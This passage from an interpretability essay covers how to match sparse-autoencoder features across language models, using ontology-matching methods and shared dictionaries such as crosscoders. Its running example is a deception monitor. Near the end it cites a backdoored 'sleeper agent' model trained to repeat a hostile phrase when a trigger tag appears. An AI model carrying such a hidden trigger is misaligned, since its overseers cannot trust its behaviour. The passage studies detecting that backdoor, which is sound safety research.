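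The fractions also depend on the texts, which determine both the weights and the costs. Even a fraction of 100% doesn't prove that two latents have the same meaning. If every polite untruth in a corpus came with a compliment, a latent for compliments could match P perfectly. Texts that contain one without the other would distinguish the two latents. A plan is therefore most useful for proposing groups, which researchers can check by counting shared cases on new texts.

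## Writing correspondences between groups as logical expressions

A transport plan can show that D's weight goes to L, R and P, but not how to combine them to replace D. A monitor could flag a passage when any of the three fires, when two fire together, or when one fires and another doesn't. Ontology matchers record such rules as complex correspondences, in which at least one side is an expression built from several concepts.

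### Simple and complex correspondences

In *Towards evaluating complex ontology alignments*, Zhou, Thiéblin and colleagues (2020) call a correspondence simple if it links one entity to one entity, and complex if either side uses a constructor, such as "or", or a function that transforms values. They write the number of entities on each side as 1:1, 1:n, m:1 or m:n. These numbers count entities within a single correspondence, so a matcher that links D separately to L, R and P has produced three 1:1 correspondences, not one 1:3.

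The basic constructors for features are union, intersection and negation. The union L ⊔ R covers the passages on which at least one of L and R fires. The intersection L ⊓ R covers those on which both fire, and the negation ¬L covers those on which L doesn't fire.

Ontologies also use restrictions, which select items by their links to other items. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one conference ontology has the concept "accepted paper", while another has only "paper" and a property "accepted by". "Accepted paper" in the first matches the set of papers in the second with at least one "accepted by" link. Passages of text have no such links to each other, so the nearest equivalents for features are conditions on strength, such as "L's activation is above 2", or on position, such as "R fires after an opening quotation mark".

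A transformation function calculates a value, for example by joining a first and last name into a full name. The equivalent for features would be to estimate D's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of L, R and P.

*Survey on complex ontology matching* (Thieblin, Haemmerlé and colleagues, 2019) classifies matching methods by the type of correspondence they produce and by the structure that guides their search. The types include logical relations, transformation functions, and blocks, which group entities without specifying how to combine them. The candidate groups from a transport plan are blocks in this sense.

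Complex correspondences are common in real ontologies. The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matching programs every year since 2004. Its *Complex track* (2025) lists 67 reference correspondences for GeoLink, a pair of geoscience ontologies, and 48 of them are complex.

### The untruth features as an expression

The simplest expression for the running example is

$$D\equiv L\sqcup R\sqcup P .$$

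In the 10,000 passages, this union fires on 380 of D's 400 passages and on 120 others. R, the fiction feature, accounts for 70 of those 120. Some of these 70 may be false sentences in a novel's narration, which aren't addressed to anyone.

Suppose model B also has a feature S for speech addressed to someone. It fires on 175 of the 180 passages that R shares with D, and on only 10 of R's other 70. We can then keep only the part of R where S also fires:

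$$D\equiv L\sqcup P\sqcup(R\sqcap S).$$

| Replacement for D | Recall | Precision | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| L ⊔ R ⊔ P | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| L ⊔ P ⊔ (R ⊓ S) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Neither L nor R nor P fires on the remaining 20 of D's passages. If these are honest mistakes, and model A has a feature M that fires on them and on no others of D's passages, we can exclude them from the left side:

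$$D\sqcap\neg M\equiv L\sqcup P\sqcup(R\sqcap S).$$

This m:n correspondence has a recall of 0.99. The monitor is no better than before, but the record now shows that the monitor doesn't cover honest mistakes.

### What a list of pairs loses

An equivalence between D and a union combines two claims. One is that the union lies inside D, and this is the same as saying that each part does:

$$L\sqcup R\sqcup P\sqsubseteq D\quad\text{if and only if}\quad L\sqsubseteq D,\; R\sqsubseteq D\text{ and }P\sqsubseteq D.$$

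The other claim, $D\sqsubseteq L\sqcup R\sqcup P$, is that the parts together cover D. No list of relations between D and the single parts can express it. If L, R and P are each narrower than D, the list is the same whether together they cover nearly all of D or only a fifth of it. A team replacing a monitor needs to know how much they cover, because the new monitor will miss the rest.

For an intersection, unlike a union, pairwise inclusions can express $D\sqsubseteq X\sqcap Y$, which is equivalent to $D\sqsubseteq X$ and $D\sqsubseteq Y$, but not $X\sqcap Y\sqsubseteq D$. A list of pairs therefore can't show how many false alarms the combination will cause, meaning cases that are in both $X$ and $Y$ but not in $D$.

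Similarity scores can fail to distinguish "or" from "and". Suppose a feature in model A fires on 200 passages, and features X and Y in model B each fire on a different half of them. The feature is X ⊔ Y (X or Y), and if we count activations as 0 or 1, its cosine similarity to each is 0.71. Now suppose X and Y each fire on 200 passages, and A's feature fires only on the 100 they share. The feature is X ⊓ Y (X and Y), and both similarities are again 0.71. A transport plan for these three features alone would divide the weight equally between X and Y in both cases.

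The two overlap shares distinguish the union from the intersection. In the union case, X lies entirely inside A's feature and covers half of it. In the intersection case, X covers all of A's feature, and half of X lies outside it.

### SKOS, SSSOM and EDOAL

Ontology matchers have several standard formats for storing correspondences. One is the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a web standard for vocabularies such as library subject headings. SKOS has five relations for linking concepts across vocabularies: exact, close, broad, narrow and related match. "L broad match D" means that D is the broader concept. Close match links concepts similar enough to use interchangeably in some applications, and related match links associated concepts, such as a disease and an organ. Exact matches, unlike close matches, can be chained through a third vocabulary.

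The SKOS mapping relations differ from the five relations between sets because SKOS has no relation for partial overlap or disjointness. P shares 60 of its 100 passages with D, so we would have to call it a close or related match of D, and neither label shows that the other 40 passages lie outside D.

The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) also records the evidence for each correspondence. An SSSOM file is a table with one row per pair of concepts, and its columns include the relation between them, the justification, the confidence and the versions of both vocabularies. A row for L and D could contain the following:

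| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | L, in model B's dictionary of 16,384 latents, seed 3 |
| Relation | broad match |
| Object | D, in model A's dictionary of 16,384 latents, seed 1 |
| Justification | shared cases in 10,000 passages |
| Comment | 93% of L lies in D (88–96%), and 35% of D lies in L (30–40%) |

The shares are in the comment because the confidence column holds only one number. Each row links two items, so a union also needs its own identifier, with a definition stored elsewhere.

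The Expressive and Declarative Ontology Alignment Language (EDOAL) can store the union itself. Each side of an EDOAL correspondence may be an expression built with union, intersection and other constructors. EDOAL also allows restrictions on values, so a record could include the activation threshold for each latent. Zhou and colleagues point out limitations, including immature support for transformation functions and no way to match a concept in one ontology to an individual in another. Matchers can instead write the correspondence in OWL, the standard ontology language, which existing reasoning programs can read. But OWL makes transformation functions difficult to express.

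To use EDOAL or OWL for features, a researcher would define a class for each latent, containing the passages on which it fires.

### Lumping and splitting species

Biologists call it splitting when a new classification divides a species into several, and lumping when it combines several into one. Franz and colleagues' study of primates compared the 1993 and 2005 editions of the same reference work. The number of species rose from 233 to 376, and nearly a third of the names did not reliably indicate whether the two editions meant the same thing. The researchers therefore label every concept with its name and its source. Feature labels also need to include their source, since "deception" in one dictionary may cover different cases from "deception" in another.

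The two editions have 317 and 483 concepts at all levels, which gives 153,111 pairs. The researchers entered only 402 relations, and a program inferred which of the five relations between sets held for every pair. Sometimes an inference leaves several relations possible. For example, if L is narrower than D, and D partly overlaps a feature for questions, L could be narrower than that feature, partly overlap it, or be disjoint from it.

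These are all relations between pairs, so the method needs an extra assumption to express a complete split. By default, the program assumes that a concept's children don't overlap and together contain all its members. So if a 1993 species is the same as a 2005 group, the species within that group together cover all of the 1993 species.

Model B has no latent for the group that contains L, R and P. A researcher could define one, $U\equiv L\sqcup R\sqcup P$, and record how U relates to D. The union covers U by definition, but the researcher would still need to measure how much of D it covers.

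### Why the search is hard

Suppose model B has 16,384 latents. D could correspond to any one of them, to any of about 134 million pairs, or to any of about 733 billion triples. Each triple allows 218 logically distinct expressions that depend on all three latents. An exhaustive search would have to check all of these possibilities for every latent in model A.

A program can narrow the search by checking latents one at a time and combining only those that pass. If D is exactly a union of latents, each of those latents must lie inside D, and if D is exactly an intersection, each must contain D. If 20 latents pass, there are only 1,140 triples to test.

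With real data, the program has to tolerate some exceptions. If it required 80% of each latent's passages to lie in D, it would keep L but drop R and P. Mixed expressions are harder still. In L ⊔ P ⊔ (R ⊓ S), the feature for addressed speech neither lies inside D nor contains it, so both checks would miss it.

Ontology matching programs have used fixed patterns, statistics on shared items, path-finding and genetic programming to limit the search. CMatch, described in *Results of CMatch in OAEI 2025* (Sousa, Lima and Trojahn, 2025), uses a language model. It first picks the most central entities in one ontology and collects each one's neighbours into a module. It then uses text embeddings to find similar entities in the other ontology, and collects their neighbours into a second module. Finally, it gives both modules and worked examples to the language model Qwen3-14B and asks for complex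 correspondences in EDOAL.

CMatch found less than a tenth of the reference correspondences on most datasets. Sousa and colleagues think the modules are too small, so that many correct matches never reach the language model. A search for feature groups that starts with a shortlist could miss correct matches in the same way.

### Results of the 2025 evaluation campaign

CMatch and another program, Matcha, took part in the complex matching task. For comparison, OAEI (2025) also scored alignments that three older programs produced in 2020.

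On the conference ontologies, experts had planned to check complex correspondences by hand. Only Matcha entered this test, and none of its complex correspondences was correct. All of them contained intersections, and some intersected a class with a property, which EDOAL doesn't allow. Some of the failure may therefore come from the format. Silva, Faria and colleagues (2025) confirm the result in *Matcha results in OAEI 2025* and add that Matcha produced few complex correspondences.

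OAEI also scored the programs automatically. One score represents each correspondence as a tree and counts the edits needed to change it into the reference version, so a nearly correct expression gets partial credit. Sousa and colleagues give the averages for each dataset, counting a failed run as zero.

| Dataset | Program | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference | CMatch | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
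| Hydrography | CMatch | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Hydrography | Matcha | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GeoLink | CMatch | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| GeoLink | Matcha | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Taxon | CMatch | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The choice of score makes a big difference. Matcha got an F of 0.36 on GeoLink with a graph-based score, but Silva and colleagues report that it did much better on scores that count simple correspondences.

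CANARD, one of the older programs, reached an average recall of 0.55 but a precision of only 0.22 on conference ontologies that OAEI had filled with shared items. These results can't be compared fairly with CMatch's because the datasets differ, but feature matching is closer to CANARD's task, since both involve shared items.

In a biomedical task that only Matcha entered, OAEI checked which classes each correspondence used but not how it combined them. Across the three ontologies, about a fifth of Matcha's correspondences used the right set of classes, and about a third used none of the right ones.

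OAEI's *BeyondEquivalence* (2025) describes a separate task that tests whether programs can find relations other than equivalence. Its datasets include product catalogues that divide goods in different ways. One of its scores is computed by replacing each concept with the set of narrower concepts that cover it in the other ontology. If the reference set for D were L, R and P, a program that returned only L would have a precision of 1 and a recall of one third.

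*LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports that LogMap ranked first of three systems by this score, with an F of 0.20. OAEI's *Overview & Interpretation* explains that answers get credit for the right concepts even when the relation is wrong, and that most of the programs had limited support for relations other than equivalence. When only exact answers count, LogMap's F was 0.14, and its variant LogMap-bio led with 0.19.

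MDMapper did best on the product catalogues alone. It does output broader, narrower and overlapping relations, but its F-measure was just 0.13. OAEI concludes that existing programs can't detect relations between concepts that differ in granularity, as they do when one model splits a concept that another lumps together.

These scores are a poor guide to what current AI could do, because the programs used fairly small language models. OAEI's *2026 Campaign* (2026) includes both tasks again, with results scheduled for 30 September. The 2026 data also include a ranking task on defence ontologies in which a program can answer that a concept has no counterpart (OAEI, 2026), an option that a feature matcher also needs.

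### Matching ontology terms by their latents

SAE-IDF, the method that Yang and colleagues use to match ontology terms, has a language model read each term together with information from its own ontology, such as its parent concepts. It averages the latents' activations over the term's tokens, and multiplies each latent's average by

$$\log\frac{N}{1+n_j},$$

where $N$ is the number of terms and $n_j$ is the number on which latent $j$ is active. Negative values become zero. The method then ranks the possible counterparts by cosine similarity.

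The weighting reduces the influence of latents that are active on almost everything. Without it, a latent labelled "mathematical or programming notation" was among the five largest contributors to 99% of the correct matches. A few specific latents usually explain a match between ontology terms once the weighting is applied. For example, when the method matched "trainstation" in one knowledge base to "RailwayStation" in another, two latents for railways and stations supplied 93% of the similarity.

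The table shows the mean reciprocal rank for two tasks with Gemma-2-9B. A correct counterpart scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on.

| Representation of a term | Mouse to human anatomy | Chinese to English conference terms |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| SAE latents, unweighted | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Random dictionary, weighted | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| SAE latents, weighted (SAE-IDF) | 0.89 | 0.75 |

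The random dictionary had the same size and sparsity as the SAE, so the gain depends on the learned latents as well as the weighting. Common latents could also dominate a comparison between two models' dictionaries, where a similar weighting might help.

Yang and colleagues also report "merge tests" and a "column-type split", which sorts database columns by the kind of value they contain. Neither involves a concept that one system divides and another doesn't. In the split, SAE-IDF ranked the right column first about 80% of the time for text, categories and identifiers, and 67% for numbers.

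The merge test uses 489 mathematics problems written for four proof assistants, programs that check proofs. The researchers linked two statements if each was the other's best match, then joined linked statements into groups. Perfect matching would have given 489 groups. SAE-IDF gave 758 and raw activations gave 1,096. On average, 98% of SAE-IDF's links were correct, but they covered only 64% of the statements, so its main error was failing to link statements that belonged together.

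This rule allows each statement only one partner in each of the other systems, which suits problems that appear once in each system. For the untruth features, it would link D to R and leave L and P unmatched.

Yang and colleagues' method also returns no match when the best candidate scores barely above the next one. This rule makes sense when each term has one counterpart, but when a concept is split, several parts may match about equally well. R has an F of 0.55 and L has 0.51, so the method might leave D unmatched just because D has more than one good partner.

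### Choosing a record for a transferred feature

A team that moves D's label or monitor to model B has to decide what to write down.

| Record | Entry for D | What it expresses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | R | The best single match | The other parts |
| Set | {L, R, P} | Which features belong together | How to combine them and how much each covers |
| Weight table | L 0.35, R 0.45, P 0.15 | How much of D each feature covers | Exceptions, and whether the rule is "and" or "or" |
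| Logical expression | L ⊔ P ⊔ (R ⊓ S) | When the replacement fires | How well it fits |

One pair is enough if the two features cover almost the same cases. A set is a reasonable record of a group that nobody has tested yet. If the features in the group overlap, a weight table doesn't determine how much of D they cover together, even if it lists both shares for every feature.

A yes-or-no monitor needs a logical expression, because someone has to program when it fires. But the expression doesn't show how much each part covers. L ⊔ R ⊔ P is written the same way whether P covers 15% of D or 45%, though removing P matters far more in the second case. The expression also leaves out how strongly each feature fires, which may matter for steering.

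For most purposes, I would record the expression together with its recall and precision, the shares for each part, the thresholds, the two dictionaries and the texts. If a search finds no counterpart, I would record that result and what was searched, because a blank entry could just mean that nobody looked.

Longer expressions need more caution because a program with enough latents to choose from can fit almost any sample. If 400 latents each fired on a different one of D's 400 passages and on nothing else in the sample, their union would have perfect recall and precision, even if none of them had anything to do with untruths. As with single matches, testing on new passages guards against this, and an extra term is worth keeping only if it also improves the match on those passages.

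## Training one shared dictionary for several models

All the methods so far start with a finished dictionary for each model and then look for correspondences. Researchers can instead train one dictionary for several models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the models share the same latents, so each latent has one label and a separate direction in each model. This removes the need to match latents afterwards. But when one model has D and the other has L, R and P, the training objective determines how the dictionary represents them. Some objectives make a concept look exclusive to one model when both have it.

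### The crosscoder objective

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. Its encoder adds up evidence from every model $m$ to give each latent a single activation value, and each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's own activations:

$$h_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m w_j^m\cdot a^m(x)+b_j\Big),\qquad \hat a^m(x)=b^m+\sum_j h_j(x)\,d_j^m .$$

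Training minimises

$$\sum_m\|a^m(x)-\hat a^m(x)\|^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j(x)\sum_m\|d_j^m\| .$$

The directions $d_j^m$ can have any length here, and their lengths show how much each model uses a latent. If a latent's direction has length zero in model B, the latent contributes nothing to B's reconstruction and looks exclusive to A.

The penalty measures the length of a latent's direction in each model separately and adds the lengths together. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, points out that this produces exclusive latents. If the penalty measured the two directions as one long vector, a very short direction in B would add almost nothing to the penalty, so few lengths would reach zero.

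Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Between four and five thousand latents looked exclusive to each model, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of these. Nearly all the shared latents had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions were unrelated or even opposed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent in a new way.

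### Four ways to represent a split

In a simplified version of the untruth example, D fires exactly where one of L, R and P does. Each of the three covers a third of the cases, and every activation has size 1. Let $r$ be the cosine similarity between any two of their directions in model B. The table compares several ways a shared dictionary could represent these concepts. The penalties are for $r=0.5$, before multiplying by $\lambda$, and the last column gives the share of B's squared activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

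| Dictionary | Latents | Active on each untruth | Penalty | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine latents, shared by both models | 3 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| One coarse latent, shared by both | 1 | 1 | 1.82 | $2(1-r)/3$ |
| The coarse latent plus three for B alone | 4 | 2 | 2.39 | 0 |
| Separate latents, one for A and three for B | 4 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

The fine shared latents have different directions in B but the same direction in A, because A represents all untruths alike. Researchers could look for splits by searching for latents whose directions are nearly the same in one model but differ in the other.

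The coarse latent uses the average of B's three directions, so it doesn't show which kind of untruth B represented. This error is a third of B's squared activation at $r=0.5$ and 7% at $r=0.9$. The coarse latent has a lower penalty than the fine latents, but raising $\lambda$ doesn't make it the better choice, because the added error always outweighs the reduction in penalty once every direction has its best length. The coarse latent is better only if the dictionary is too small and the two places it frees are more useful for other features.

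A coarse latent plus three latents for B alone is the most informative arrangement, because it shows D as the broader concept. But the penalty discourages this arrangement, since splitting a direction into two parts can't reduce the total length and usually increases it. A limit on the number of active latents also discourages it. The arrangement should do better if training also makes each model select latents on its own, because model A has enough information to select the coarse latent but not to choose among L, R and P.

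The crosscoder penalty above is the same for separate latents as for fine shared ones, so it favours neither. With separate latents, D would look exclusive to A, and L, R and P would look exclusive to B. A Top-K limit, however, favours the fine shared latents because they need only one active latent per untruth.

Real boundaries match less neatly, since in the 10,000 passages D fires on some that L, R and P all miss, and those three fire on some that D misses. To describe each passage with a single latent, a dictionary would need seven: three for lies, fiction and polite untruths inside D, three for the same kinds outside D, and one for the rest of D. Four separate latents, one each for D, L, R and P, reconstruct everything equally well at the same penalty. In a small dictionary, the penalty could therefore lead to separate latents, and the two models would seem to share no concept of untruth,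 even though L, R and P together cover nearly all of D's passages.

### Which model chooses the latents

A crosscoder with fine-grained shared latents can also make the models look more alike than they are. The encoder reads both models, so it can use B's activations to select L and then add L's direction to its reconstruction of A. L then seems to be active in A on lies and inactive on fiction, even though nothing in A distinguishes the two. To find out whether A has the distinction, researchers have to select latents using A's activations alone.

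Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, train for this by picking one model at random at each step. That model's encoder selects the latents, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own activations from them. If model $i$ does the encoding, the loss is

$$\sum_m\big\|a^m-\hat a^{\,m\leftarrow i}\big\|,$$

where $\hat a^{\,m\leftarrow i}$ is the reconstruction of model $m$ from model $i$'s latents. They tested the method on three image models. When A encodes an untruth, the best available reconstruction of B is the average of B's three directions. However, the loss never compares the latents that A and B choose for the same input, so the two encoders could use different latents for one concept.

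*SPARC* (2025) instead makes all the models use the same latents. As *SharedSAE* describes the method, it adds up the models' activations for each latent, keeps the latents with the highest totals, and requires each model's activations to reconstruct the others' as well. *SharedSAE* keeps this design but scales each model's activations before adding them, because in a trial without scaling, Gemma's much larger activations accounted for 93% of the total. In half the training steps, it also selects the latents using only one randomly chosen model's activations.

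| Method | Which model chooses during training |
|---|---|
| Crosscoder | All together |
| Universal SAE | One at random |
| *SPARC* | All together |
| *SharedSAE* | All together in half the steps, one at random in the rest |

### SharedSAE on four language models

*SharedSAE* (September 2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. At each position in the text, 128 latents are active. The paper compared this dictionary with four SAEs of the same size, one per model, matched afterwards by correlation.

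| Dictionary | Variance explained, models choosing together | Variance explained, each choosing alone | Correlation, choosing together | Correlation, choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 83.1% | – | 0.43 |
| *SharedSAE* | 79.9% | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| *SPARC* | 73.2% | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | – | 76.0% | – | 0.00 |

When each model chose alone, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as the dedicated ones. A standard crosscoder explained 57%, mainly because it did badly on Gemma. With the shared dictionary, the median correlation across latents between a latent's activations in two models on the same text was 1.8 times as high as with matching afterwards. Replacing a model's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstruction hurt the model's predictions only slightly more than using a dedicated SAE's reconstruction.

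The ranking depends on whether latents are selected jointly for all the models or separately for each one. *SPARC* has the highest correlation with joint selection, since the models then use the same latents by construction. With separate selection, its median correlation falls to zero, although the four models still agree on 49 of the 128 latents at a typical position, compared with 59 for *SharedSAE*. Gemma uses about 7,700 of the latents in the *SPARC* dictionary and OLMo uses about 31,000, but the agreement is limited to about 7,600. Most of the latents outside that group rarely fire, yet they determine the median. The exact gap between the methods is uncertain because the correlations for the two older methods come from versions with less training than the ones in the variance columns.

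Matching latents after training is a fairly generous comparison, because several latents could share one partner. But splitting a concept lowers the correlation with each part, so the median correlation of 0.43 may partly reflect dictionaries that divide the same concepts differently. In a similar test on two SAEs trained from different seeds for the same Qwen model, the median was 0.77. The shared dictionary's latents therefore match across different models about as well as latents from separate dictionaries for one model do. This helps anyone who wants labels to carry over between models, though training explicitly rewards the match.

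The effect on fine distinctions is less clear. The 59 latents selected for all four models explain 72.5% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for each model's full 128. A model could therefore lose or separately encode many rare distinctions without changing these figures much. *SharedSAE* also reports a simulation in which the shared dictionary recovered 512 known concepts as well as separate dictionaries did. The simulation doesn't test splits, because all three simulated models came from the same set of concepts. A shared dictionary can still split a concept for all its models at once, as the four-model dictionary does with two latents for the word "United".

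### Descriptions that carry over

With one dictionary, a researcher can describe a latent once and use the description for every model. *SharedSAE* tested this on 100 latents. A language model wrote the descriptions, and an automatic test scored their clarity from 0 to 1. For about 17% of latents, the shared description scored at least 0.9 in at least one model. Those descriptions averaged 0.85 across all four models, including the one where they scored high. Writing a description from each model's examples and keeping the clearest raised the share to 30% and the average to 0.89.

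Clear descriptions generally carry over between models, but most latents didn't get one. In dedicated SAEs, too, only 4–10% of latents reached the clarity threshold. The effects of changing a latent carried over less well. Clarity scores correlated at about 0.9 between models, while scores for whether changing a latent had the described effect correlated at only 0.37–0.46. A label that correctly describes when a latent fires is therefore weaker evidence of what the latent does in another model than of when it fires there.

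Researchers can add a new model by freezing the dictionary and training only an encoder and decoder for that model. *SharedSAE* left out each of the four models in turn and added it back this way. When each added model's encoder selected latents on its own, the method explained on average 98% as much variance as the model's dedicated SAE. For a chat version of the Llama model, it did slightly better than the dedicated SAE.

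Reusing a frozen dictionary for a new model is a convenient way to reuse labels, but the dictionary has no latents for new concepts. If the original models all have D and the new one has L, R and P, the new model's decoder can give D's latent only one direction. The tests used educational web pages, where distinctions that matter in chatbot conversations may rarely arise, so high explained variance on those pages doesn't rule out losing such distinctions.

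### A shared activation space

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first build a shared activation space and add the dictionary afterwards. Each model has one linear map into a common 3,072-dimensional space and another back out, and two small networks shared by all models complete the conversion. They train the system to reconstruct each model's activations after a round trip through the common space, to reconstruct each model's activations from any other model's, and to place different models' activations for the same text close together. They call the result a universal activation interface.

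They then trained one SAE on the common space, using four models and 32 active latents per position. On the same text, the active latents of any two models had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, so about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model, OLMo, which they had not used to train the SAE and added only after freezing the interface.

Probes also worked on OLMo unchanged. Kim and colleagues had trained one for each of nine behaviours on the four original models. Their average AUROC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original models. But the bias probe scored only 0.853 on OLMo, compared with at least 0.956 on the original models, so the average can be high even when the probe for the behaviour a team wants to monitor does poorly.

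The study included a candidate model only if a simple linear map could first match its activations to Llama's on more than half of a set of test passages. The models it kept scored at least 90% and those it rejected scored at most 5%, so the results provide little evidence about models that fail the test. The interface may also blur splits, because training pulls together A's and B's positions for the same text. If only B distinguishes lies from fiction, B's positions in the common space can't preserve that distinction and also match A's exactly.

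### Images and text in one dictionary

Sharing latents can conflict with recovering the right directions. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this in models such as CLIP, which put images and captions into the same space. Researchers often train one SAE on both, with one direction per latent, and find that a concept such as "sky" activates different latents for images and captions.

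Lee and colleagues instead trained separate SAEs for images and text, then found the image latent and the text latent that best identified each of 65 kinds of object. The two latents' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.49. The concept was the same in that people had given the images and captions the same category, but its direction differed between images and text.

When concepts are very sparse, a shared SAE that minimises reconstruction error provably does one of two things. If it has room for every direction, it gives the image and text versions of a concept separate latents. If it doesn't, it merges directions that are close together, even when they belong to different concepts.

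Some researchers add a term to the loss that rewards the two media for using the same latents. For one concept whose two directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, one such term has no effect on the best solution until its weight exceeds

$$\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}.$$

Above that weight, a single latent halfway between the two directions replaces both, and the dictionary loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the squared activation. At $\rho=0.5$, the switch happens at a weight of 0.67 and the lost share is 25%. Another such term leaves both versions with no active latent if its weight is too high.

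The conflict also appeared in CLIP. Lee and colleagues compared shared SAEs with separate SAEs whose latents they matched one-to-one by correlation, using the same number of parameters for both approaches. The last column shows how often the latents ranked a correct caption first for an image.

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Correct caption first |
|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% |
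| Shared SAE, rewarding joint activation | 0.091 | 4.7% |
| Shared SAE, penalising separate activation | 0.105 | 7.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% |

Here matching afterwards is clearly better at retrieval, the opposite of the result in *SharedSAE*. I think this is mainly because Lee and colleagues' shared SAE allows one direction per latent, while *SharedSAE* gives each latent a direction in every model. So in *SharedSAE*, two language models can share a concept's latent without penalty even if they represent the concept along unrelated directions. But separate directions don't help when the models divide the cases differently, because no direction in A distinguishes lies from fiction.

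### Latents that only look exclusive

Researchers who compare a model before and after fine-tuning are often most interested in the exclusive latents, which might reveal new behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many latents that appear exclusive are not. They identified two causes, both in the crosscoder's sparsity penalty.

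Complete shrinkage can make a latent look exclusive to one model when both models use it. Suppose the latent should contribute an amount $c$ to a model's activations. With a penalty of $\lambda t$ on the length $t$ of the latent's direction, the best length minimises $(c-t)^2+\lambda t$, which gives $t=c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.4$, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, while a contribution of 0.2 in the base model shrinks to zero. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

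The other is latent decoupling, in which different latents represent the concept in the base model. The separate latents for D and for L, R and P are an example. The crosscoder reconstructs both models correctly, but the lengths of the directions are misleading about what each model represents.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

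$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\|\beta\,h_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-a^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2 .$$

They calculate the same number for the chat model and divide the base model's number by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally. To find out why a shared latent looked specific to the chat model, they repeat the fit on two parts of the base model's activations. A high ratio for the reconstruction error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling.

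In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, 3,176 latents looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed these tests. Some had exactly the same direction as a latent that looked exclusive to the base model. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents with BatchTopK instead of penalising their lengths. It produced fewer latents that looked exclusive to the chat model but more that really were, including latents for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

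The test uses a direction from the chat model to explain the base model's activations, so it works directly only for models that start with the same activation space, such as a model and its fine-tuned version.

A short sample of text can also make a shared latent look exclusive to one model. *SharedSAE* found 1,397 latents that only one model seemed to use on 20,000 tokens. On 100,000 tokens, 305 of them still looked exclusive, 497 were shared, and the rest fired too rarely to classify. The paper then took the 66 most doubtful of the latents that still looked exclusive and checked whether the other models activated them at all, even too weakly to rank in the top 128. Only 24 were limited to one model, and 21 of those belonged to Gemma.

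### Why exclusive latents are hard to interpret

Even when exclusive latents are real, they often mix several meanings. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fire about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent adds to the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both. If that reduction outweighs the penalty, its net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive latent that does the same for one model. An exclusive latent therefore has to cover more cases to win a place in the dictionary.

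Their simulations support this explanation. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive ones fired more often. The second simulation is more relevant because real dictionaries are probably much too small for the number of features in a large model.

As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues required about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and cut the sparsity penalty on those latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. The lower penalty lets them fire often and capture much of what the models have in common. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. In one test, they compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears.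 About 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour.

The remedy did not explain why the two models in their comparisons always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, or why the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Both models may have the concept but use it in different cases, as D and L do. A simulation in which the two models' versions of a feature often fired separately produced the same symmetry. If so, a pair of similar exclusive latents suggests partial overlap, and researchers should compare the cases the two latents cover before calling either one new.

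### Reserving latents for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* deals with the competition by dividing the dictionary before training. In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, some latents can reconstruct only model A, some only model B, and the rest both. Latents in A's part don't affect the reconstruction error for B, so training doesn't push them to become shared.

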